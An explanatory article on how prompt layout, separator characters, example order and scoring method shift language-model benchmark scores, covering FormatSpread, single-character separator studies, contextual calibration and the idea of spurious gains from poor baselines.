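# Prompt-format sensitivity and spurious elicitation gains in language models

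## What is measured when a language model takes a test?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage that each model gets right. Prompt-format sensitivity is the tendency of that percentage to change when a researcher alters parts of the input that carry no meaning for the task, such as spacing, capital letters or the label in front of a question. The score can change by tens of percentage points. This is a problem for research on new methods, because researchers usually judge a method by the difference between two scores. If a badly chosen format has lowered the smaller score, part of the apparent improvement comes only from reversing that effect.

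### Tokens and next-token prediction

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including any instructions and examples. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). To produce a sentence, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, runs the model again, and repeats this until it reaches a stopping point.

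Decoding settings determine how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn that these settings can affect a score considerably. They write as maintainers of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks.

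A language model processes the instruction, the question and the blank line between them all as tokens. Even a space at the end of a prompt can matter, because it may change how the tokenizer splits the text and produce a sequence that was rare in the model's training data. Biderman and colleagues therefore move such spaces to the start of the answer.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

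Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Given only a quiz question, it may well write another question instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is a base model.

Instruction-tuned models, such as ChatGPT, are trained further on requests and good responses to them, often guided by human ratings of their answers. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), these models respond fairly reliably to direct questions without careful prompt design or long examples.

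A reasoning model works through a problem at length in writing before answering, without being asked to. Developers train this behaviour mainly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. The written reasoning takes extra computation with each use, and many products let the user switch it on or off.

A sensible test depends on the type of model. A base model needs a text whose natural continuation is the answer, while an instruction-tuned model needs a clear request. A reasoning model also needs an output limit long enough to finish its working, because otherwise the output may be cut off before it gives an answer to mark.

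### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. For a short multiple-choice question it might look like this:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions in front of the one that counts. With a single example, the set-up is called one-shot:

```
Which planet has the largest mass?
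A. Saturn
B. Neptune
C. Jupiter
D. Uranus
Answer: C

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defined the terms in this sense. Its few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. The examples do not change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the paper deliberately leaves open whether the model learns a task from them or only recognises one from its training. The paper also called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, even for people. For example, someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash cannot be sure what the table should contain.

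Solved examples give the model information about both the subject and the form of the answer. In the prompt above, the Jupiter question helps little with the Mercury question, but it does show that a single capital letter follows "Answer:".

GPT-3's results show the effect of form alone on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the word must end the sentence, so the model also assigns probability to other reasonable continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several solved examples, and accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4%. With only one example, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none. They suggest that the model may need several examples to recognise the pattern.

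### Two ways to get an answer

Once the prompt is ready, a researcher can get an answer from the model by ranking the allowed options or by letting it write its own.

Ranking directly compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters. Suppose that, after the zero-shot planet question, the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.20, each of the other three letters less than 0.10, and the word "The" 0.50. The answer under ranking is B, which is correct. Under greedy decoding, the same model would write "The" and perhaps go on to "The closest planet is Mercury." A marking program would count this as correct if it also searches for the text of the options, but not if it accepts only a letter.

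Hugging Face, which hosts a public ranking of open models, published *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* after a dispute over why the same models had such different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In an example from the post, a model gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three letters, but its most probable token overall is "Zygote", which is not among the options. The model gets the point if scoring compares only the four letters, but not if it uses the text the model generates.

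Ranking becomes more complicated when the options are whole phrases. The score of an option y made of tokens y₀, y₁, … after a prompt x is then a sum of logarithms:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + …

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so summing them tends to give longer options lower scores. Take a one-token option with probability 0.3 and a two-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5. The sums are −1.20 and −1.39, so the short option scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.20 and −0.69, and the long option scores higher. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used the per-token version on most tasks. On three datasets they instead divided the option's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "Answer:", because this gave better results on a separate set of development questions.

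The alternative to ranking is generation, which *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. The researcher wraps a question q in instructions to make a prompt I(q), draws a text y from the model's distribution p(y | I(q)), and applies a function, extract(y), that returns the answer. This last step, answer extraction, is usually a pattern search, which can fail on a correct answer in an unexpected form. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their function for each model and dataset to keep the number of unreadable outputs low. Biderman and colleagues doubt that one pattern can work for all models. They add that without the extraction code or the raw outputs, an outsider can hardly tell whether a model failed to follow the format or failed to answer correctly.

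A newer approach uses a second model to grade answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions, let each model answer freely, and had another model check the response against a reference answer. The rankings of several models changed significantly.

Practical limits often determine which method researchers use. Ranking suits base models and weak models, which may be unable to write a usable answer, but it requires access to probabilities that many companies do not expose. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a test of higher mathematics, therefore used ranking for open models, whose parameters can be downloaded, and generation for closed ones. Some of the gap between open and closed models in such a comparison may come from the difference in method.

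### What a score belongs to

A score is the share of questions in a set for which the extracted answer matches the correct one. It depends on the model, the prompt, the decoding settings, the rule for extracting the answer, and the question set. "The model scores 70%" is shorthand for a statement about all five. The shorthand is harmless in a comparison between models if the other four are the same for every model and suit each one.

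A low test score may reflect a model's trouble with the answer format rather than a lack of knowledge. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In one set-up, the prompt contained only the question, and the program ranked the full text of each possible answer. In the other, the prompt listed the options with letters, and the program ranked the letters. The model scored 72.4% the first way and 26.5% the second, which is about what guessing among four options would give. After looking at the model's outputs, the researchers concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They point out that if lettered options had been the standard from the start, the field might have decided that the model's training data was worthless.

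The best layout also differs between models. On the harder half of the same benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B dropped from 38.0% to 26.6% when the options had letters, while Mistral-7B, a later open model, rose from 50.1% to 72.4%. A researcher could reasonably have chosen either layout in advance, and each would have put one of the two models at a disadvantage.

A model's score also depends on which questions the test includes. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has 164 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the usual 95% confidence interval extends almost 8 points either side of the score, even if the prompt stays the same. Gaps of two or three points on a test of this size are therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

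Published papers often omit details of the test set-up that readers need. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models. They argue that a capability claim without the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

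### Elicitation, baselines and spurious gains

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, tools or light training. The term is most common in safety testing, where the worry is that a test will miss something a model can do. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, says the score should reflect what someone could plausibly get out of the model with further enhancement after training. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute cites research estimating that elicitation techniques improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

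*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it can be unclear whether worked examples or a little fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had or created a new one. Changes to format alone are the easiest to judge, because it is hard to see how a different separator could teach a model chemistry.

A baseline is the ordinary set-up against which researchers compare a new technique. Call its score B, and call the score with the new technique T. The reported gain is T − B. Now let O be the score that the same model reaches with an ordinary prompt and scorer, correctly set up. The baseline is a poor baseline if B is lower than O, and the reported gain then splits in two:

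T − B = (T − O) + (O − B)

The second part, O − B, is the spurious elicitation gain, which is not a standard term. It covers the points that the technique only recovers after a poor baseline has lost them. If B is 40%, O is 55% and T is 60%, the reported gain is 20 points, of which 15 are spurious and 5 are new. If T does not reach O, the whole gain is spurious. The model does answer those extra questions correctly, so "spurious" refers to the credit that the technique receives for them. In practice, O is hard to obtain because it has to be measured, and the right ordinary set-up can differ between models, as it does for GPT-NeoX and Mistral.

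Some of the best-known gains in measured ability came from changing only the prompt. Across the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested, step-by-step prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, raised scores by as much as 41.6 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and 66.9 on school word problems, compared with asking for an immediate answer. Adding examples can have a similar effect. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. The first score alone would have led a reader to underestimate how many of the facts GPT-3 knew. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training text. If so, GPT-3 already had the knowledge to earn many of the 27 extra points, and a clearer prompt might have recovered some of them without any examples.

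## How far can a score move when only the layout of the prompt changes?

In June 2023 the machine-learning researcher Armen Aghajanyan posted that an internal model had gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU, from a score in the 40s, when the answer options were labeled "(A)" instead of "A". Evidence about prompt format was still largely anecdotal. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect systematically in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their program, FormatSpread, generates many layouts of the same prompt and estimates the gap between the best and worst scores.

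### Which prompts count as the same

A study of layout needs a rule for deciding which prompts differ only in layout. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, meaning a set of rules that build a format out of small parts. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon followed by a space, and a slot for the text. Another string joins the fields together. In symbols:

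field = f(d) s ⟨text⟩

format = field₁ c field₂ c … c fieldₙ

Here d is the descriptor, f sets its capitals, s is the separator, and c is the string between fields. The paper's own example has two fields:

```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>
```

The grammar treats both of the following as equivalent to it. The version in capitals changes f and s:

```
PASSAGE - <text> || ANSWER - <text>
```

The version on two lines changes f and c:

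```
passage: <text>
answer: <text>
```

A separate rule for lists of options can label the items with letters, digits or Roman numerals and write the labels as "(A)", "[A]" or "A.". If an instruction asks for "A or B" and the options become I and II, the program changes the instruction to match.

Two formats are equivalent if the same rules build them and their descriptors are the same words. The researchers did not allow synonyms, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". They also ruled out unnatural combinations, such as a line break after "Input:" when the next field continues on the same line. They permitted only values that people typically use in prompts, and checked that the grammar could reproduce the formats of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The results therefore concern prompts that a researcher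 might plausibly write, not ones designed to trick the model.

### Searching for the best and the worst format

The performance spread of a model on a task is its best accuracy minus its worst accuracy across a set of equivalent formats. If m(pᵢ, D) is the accuracy with format pᵢ on the question set D, then

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Measuring this directly takes a lot of compute. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, one model has to produce 320,000 answers for a single task, and most of them go to formats that are neither the best nor the worst. Sclar and colleagues treated the search as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler with a limited number of coins and a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Their method, FormatSpread, uses Thompson sampling.

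1. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy that the format might have. The distribution is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters roughly count right and wrong answers. Every format starts from the accuracy of the task's original format. If that was 60%, the starting point is Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 0.60.
2. The program draws one random value from each distribution and selects the format with the highest draw.
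3. It runs that format on a small batch of new questions, for example 20, and updates the distribution. If the model gets 16 right, Beta(7.5, 5) becomes Beta(23.5, 9), and the mean rises to 0.72.
4. It repeats these draws until it has spent half the budget. It then spends the other half looking for the worst format by selecting the lowest draw each time, starting from everything it has recorded so far.

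A format with few answers so far has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces an extreme draw and gets another trial, while a format with many mediocre answers almost never does. With a budget of 51,200 answers per task, this method came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the formats came within 4 points, and Upper Confidence Bound, another standard bandit method, came within 11. FormatSpread needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret. Testing GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, cost less than $10 per task on average.

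### Results for the models of 2023

The main experiment used 53 tasks (19 multiple-choice and 34 classification) with 1,000 questions each. It tested two open model families, Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples. The researchers kept the same examples in the same order for every format, because changing the order can also move scores. Unless stated otherwise, they scored answers by ranking the allowed options.

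With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had spreads of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and several spreads exceeded 70 points. The best-known gap is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Large spreads remained in bigger models, with five examples instead of one, and after instruction tuning.

A change of punctuation produced one of the largest gaps. The task asks the model to classify a short passage as a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among the four categories would score about 25%, so the colons pushed the model towards wrong categories rather than just making it uncertain. The order reversed when Sclar and colleagues changed the scoring rule to require that the model's written output begin with the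 correct answer. The model then scored 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them.

Most small changes matter far less. A single change, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 11% of cases under ranking and in 24% under the stricter rule for written output.

A researcher cannot easily predict which format changes will matter. The team tested 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with LLaMA-2-7B. The separator after the descriptor and the numbering style each visibly changed the distribution of scores on a little under half of the tasks, while capitalization did so on 3%. The team also tested sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about a third of these sequences, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. Improving a prompt one small edit at a time is therefore an unreliable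 way to find a good format, at least for these models.

A format's performance on one model is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. If format A beat format B on LLaMA-2-7B, it also beat B on LLaMA-2-13B 57.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the better format was the same in only 61.1% of pairs.

This weak agreement affects comparisons between models. Suppose that one model beats another by at least 2 points with some format. Sclar and colleagues calculated how likely the losing model would be to win by at least 2 points if both used a different, equivalent format. The probability was 14.1% for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Ordinary significance tests offer limited protection because they measure uncertainty about the choice of questions and treat the format as fixed. In 76%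 of the reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, both of the contradictory results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions.

The researchers then ran a wider search, with 320 formats per task, on two models that were expensive to run. LLaMA-2-70B, with one solved example, had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, which is higher than the 76 that later papers usually cite. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, and its spread was at least 14.8 on a quarter of the tasks. OpenAI did not give access to GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so the team scored its written output. In the open models they tested, this method produced larger spreads than ranking did. GPT-3.5 still had smaller spreads than LLaMA-2-70B, so it was probably the more robust model.

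### A single character between the examples

FormatSpread changes several parts of a prompt together. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates solved examples. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, hash sign, question mark and line break. They tested instruction-tuned versions of three open model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

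They used the LM Evaluation Harness, but changed two of its settings. According to the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*, the program by default puts a blank line between examples and a space before each answer. Su and colleagues replaced the blank line with the character under test and removed the space. With a question mark as the separator, the planet questions from the previous section would look roughly like this:

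```
Which planet has the largest mass?
A. Saturn
B. Neptune
C. Jupiter
D. Uranus
Answer:C?Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A person could still read this, but it is easy to see how the question mark might cast doubt on the answer "C", or how the next question might look like a continuation of it. The MMLU scores varied widely, in percentages of correct answers:

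| Model | Best | Worst | Mean of 30 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 49.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 | 45.6 |

Su and colleagues report a 23.5-point spread for Qwen in their summary, but their full results include a lower score with the dollar sign.

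GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the largest spread, and two separator characters caused most of it. It scored 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon, while the other 28 characters gave scores between 61.0% and 78.6%. Some of the lost points may come from answers that were not extracted correctly. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities, so the team extracted the answers from GPT-4o's text, using a new rule because the harness's rule failed. The exclamation mark, the best separator for three of the four open models, was GPT-4o's third worst.

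On the other tests, too, one character often accounts for much of the spread. Gemma's spread on CommonsenseQA was 16.4 points, but 29 of the 30 characters gave scores between 79.0% and 81.4%, and the other, the question mark, gave 65.0%. The spreads on ARC-Challenge were much smaller, from 1.8 points for Qwen to 10.5 for Gemma.

Su and colleagues write that a tester could put any model in the lead by changing the separator. Their full MMLU results support a weaker claim. When the three small models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with five, and Llama with none. Llama can come first only if the tester gives the other two models worse separators. That could happen by accident when a researcher copies scores from papers with different set-ups.

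They also conclude that larger models are no more robust, based on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. The larger model had a slightly smaller spread on MMLU (16.1 points against 18.3) and ARC-Challenge (2.6 against 5.8), but a larger one on CommonsenseQA (40.0 against 29.1). This evidence is mixed and comes from one pair of models, but it does show that a model with a much higher average score can still lose 40 points to a poor separator.

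#### Why the separator might matter

The researchers looked for a cause using a simple lookup task. The prompt lists key-value pairs, and the model must return the value for a given key. Llama-3.1-8B scored anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator.

Su and colleagues then compared the line break with the space and measured how strongly the model relied on each key in the list. Language models use attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. The correct key's attention score, relative to the other keys, was 25% higher with the line break, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 15.59). They conclude that a good separator steers attention towards the relevant part of the prompt.

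This explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only one model, one artificial task and two separators. The scores come from feature ablation, which replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes, so they measure a token's influence on the answer and not the attention weights directly. A model that answers correctly more often must be using the right key more, whatever the mechanism. The experiment does locate the failure, because it shows that the model has more trouble finding the relevant item in the prompt when the separator is poor.

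#### Telling the model what the separator is

The researchers next added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the examples were multiple-choice questions with answers, separated by the character in question. Average scores rose for all three models they tested this way. The table also gives the spread across the 30 characters with and without the line, calculated from the researchers' full results.

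| Test and model | Mean before | Mean after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |

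Su and colleagues describe this as a gain in robustness, but only the average improved consistently. The spread hardly changed for either Llama model on MMLU, and it grew by 17 points for the smaller one on CommonsenseQA.

The line also adds more to the CommonsenseQA prompts than to the MMLU prompts. The harness's MMLU prompts already begin with a description of the task, and the team only inserted the separator's name into it. For CommonsenseQA, they added the whole description. The two largest gains in the table, 26 and 28 points, are both on CommonsenseQA, so some of the improvement may come from simply telling the model that the questions are multiple-choice.

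A research team could have presented that line as a new prompting technique and reported a 28-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B. About three quarters of that gain would have been spurious, because the model scored 50.9% with a plain line break and no added description, 21 points above its average for the 30 characters.

The other remedy they tried was to fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a public instruction dataset, once with the usual line breaks in the conversation format and once with randomly chosen characters in their place. They judged the method a failure because the random characters brought no consistent improvement. However, both versions were already very stable. The version trained with line breaks scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 characters. They do not give results for the model before fine-tuning, so the cause of this stability is unknown.

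That 3-billion-parameter model also scored higher on MMLU than Llama-3.1-8B did with its best separator. When a small model beats a larger one from the same family, the test set-up is probably lowering the larger model's score. Su and colleagues say their set-up "does not aim to achieve the best scores for any model". They wanted a consistent procedure that resembles how people paste examples into a chat.

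This affects their most quoted comparison, which equates the spreads of 18.3 to 29.4 points on MMLU with three years of progress, measured by the rise in the best published score since April 2022. The comparison is a fair indication of the size of the spreads, but it doesn't mean that a good separator adds three years of progress to a model. People who publish record scores have every reason to choose a good prompt, whereas the low end of each spread comes from an unusual separator in a set-up that was already lowering scores. The spreads therefore show how many points a bad separator can hide.

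### How to read the largest numbers

A spread is a worst case, and it never shrinks as a researcher tries more formats. When Sclar and colleagues simulated an increase from 10 formats to 20, the spread grew by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Their 76-point figure is also the largest result from many combinations of task and model, so it is a poor estimate of the spread on an ordinary test.

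The standard deviation better describes the typical effect. Across 500 formats, the median standard deviation per task was about 4 points. If scores were normally distributed with that standard deviation, two randomly chosen formats would differ by 4.5 points on average. The best and worst of ten would differ by about 12 points, and the best and worst of 100 by about 20. Real scores are less regular, as the GPT-4o results show, but the calculation shows how a single model can have modest typical variation and a very large spread.

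The 4.5-point figure is more relevant to a researcher comparing a new technique with a baseline. Using one format for the baseline and another for the technique can shift the score that much, even if nobody searches for a bad prompt. Format alone could explain a reported gain of 3 points. It could explain a gain of 30 points only if the baseline were unusually bad, which a single character in the prompt can cause.

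The spread also does not measure a spurious gain, because an ordinary, correctly set-up prompt may score anywhere between the best and worst formats. In the separator experiments, the most obvious ordinary prompt would use the harness's default separator, a blank line, but that was not one of the 30 options.

LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 are now old models, and their results are mainly of historical interest. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) applied almost the same grammar to newer models. Across ten tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, and 3.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The spread on individual tasks still reached 8 to 10 points for the two large models. Seleznyov and colleagues infer that larger models are more robust to format changes.

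The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread. The grammar produces tidy layouts, and the solved examples in each prompt use the same layout as the question, so the model can follow the pattern. A stray character between two examples can make it unclear where one ends and the next begins. Large models seem to handle an unfamiliar but consistent layout well, but they are less reliable when the parts of a prompt run together.

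Some of the remaining disagreement is about scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid rules for extracting answers from model output. However, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of 140,000 answers from four instruction-tuned models, found that some models were much more sensitive than others, and the literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats format sensitivity as a general weakness.

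Sclar and colleagues recommend that papers report the range of scores across plausible formats. They encourage researchers to run FormatSpread whenever they compare their own system with an unmodified model, so that the comparison is fair to the baseline. They don't ask this of someone building a product, who can choose a format that works well and keep it.

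## Why does the order of examples or options change the answer?

FormatSpread kept the solved examples in one fixed order while it varied the layout, because order is also a source of error. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues put two labelled film reviews before each test review and asked the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 whether the test review was positive or negative. The model scored 88.5% when the negative example came first, but 51.3%, close to chance, when the same two examples were swapped.

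They then drew ten random sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, and order often mattered as much as the choice of examples. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples in the prompt.

### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues trace these swings to three biases. One is majority label bias, where the model tends to predict whichever label is most common among the examples. It is most extreme with a single example, because the model often repeats that example's label. They say this is why accuracy on DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

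Recency bias is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can be the stronger of the two biases. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, GPT-3 answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. The two-example result fits this pattern, since the bad order ended with the negative review, and a model that answers "Negative" to nearly everything scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of both labels.

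The same thing happens when the answers are facts rather than labels. With four solved examples in the prompt, about half of GPT-3's answers on a fact-retrieval test repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only about a quarter of the time. The model overused the answers from the last two examples by 14 and 16 percentage points, and those from the first two by about 8 each.

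Common token bias comes from training rather than from the prompt. The model gives words that are more frequent in its training text a higher probability, whatever the question is. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of every topic, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67.

### Contextual calibration

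The three biases usually add up to a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, including many negative ones, so the usual 50% cut-off produced a lot of false positives. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy, so the model was separating good reviews from bad ones quite well.

Finding the best cut-off directly requires labelled data, which a few-shot test is supposed to do without. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the bias by keeping the whole prompt and replacing the test review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A":

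```
Review: The plot drags.
Answer: Negative

Review: A lovely film.
Answer: Positive

Review: N/A
Answer:
```

An unbiased model should give each label 50% here. With a similar prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Contextual calibration uses this result to correct the real answers. Let p be the vector of label probabilities for a test input, and p_cf the vector for the content-free input. The corrected scores are

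q = softmax(W p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

The softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities without changing which is largest. The matrix W divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input, so the rule amounts to

answer = the label y with the largest P(y | input) / P(y | empty input)

Suppose a model gives a review probabilities of 0.7 for Positive and 0.3 for Negative, but gives the empty input 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for Positive and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for Negative, so the corrected answer is Negative. The answer changes because the review lowered the probability of Positive from 0.8 to 0.7. With two labels, this correction is the same as moving the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to its probability on the empty input, here 0.8.

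Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder token. The table gives accuracy with four examples, averaged over five random sets.

| Task | 2.7B before | 2.7B after | 175B before | 175B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC (6 question types) | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| CB (inference, 3 labels) | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
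| RTE (inference, 2 labels) | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| LAMA (fact retrieval) | 35.8 | 37.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

Across the six classification tasks, the average gain was about 15 points for the small model and 9 for the large one. The large model gained almost nothing on SST-2 but 25 points on AGNews. Some gains with no examples or one example were larger. On DBPedia, the 175-billion-parameter model rose from 22.0% to 59.7% with no examples.

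The method's weak point is its assumption that an empty input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a counterexample from tasks where the model judges whether one sentence answers or follows from another. If both sentences are "N/A", they match, so the model may reasonably lean towards "yes". Calibration then treats this sensible answer as bias and overcorrects. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled test questions and averages over several draws, but *Batch Calibration* found that this also failed on a sentence-pair task. Like ranking, these methods also need the model's probabilities.

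### All the orders of the same four examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues isolated the effect of example order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). They used four SST-2 reviews as examples, two positive and two negative, and tested all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, close to that of models trained on the full dataset of more than 60,000 reviews, while others gave around 50%. Larger models varied less on SST-2, but they were still sensitive to order on other tasks, such as telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

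A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. Between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, the rank correlation of the 24 scores was 0.05, so the ranking for one was almost useless for predicting the ranking for the other. Label patterns, such as two negatives followed by two positives, did not transfer either.

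The best order of examples depends on the sum of a model's biases, so it can differ between models even though recency bias alone should favour the same patterns in all of them. If a model already leans towards "Positive", a prompt that ends with negative examples may cancel the lean, but the same prompt would worsen the bias of a model that leans towards "Negative".

The bad orders mostly produced very lopsided answers, as Zhao's account predicts. Calibration raised the scores a lot, but the differences between orders stayed large. If order only shifted the probabilities by a constant, calibration would have brought all 24 orders to about the same score. So order must also affect how well the model tells the classes apart.

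Lu and colleagues wanted to choose a good order without any labelled data beyond the four examples. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of the 24 orders, let the model continue the prompt, so that it writes new reviews in the same format.
2. Pool these reviews and discard the labels that the model wrote for them, which may be wrong.
3. Classify the whole pool with each order as the prompt, and count how often each label comes out.
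4. Keep the four orders with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the labels.

If p_v is the share of the pool that gets label v, the entropy is −Σ p_v log p_v. An order under which the model labels 90% of the pool positive has an entropy of 0.33. The method would instead keep an order under which the model labels 55% positive, because its entropy is 0.69, close to the maximum for two labels.

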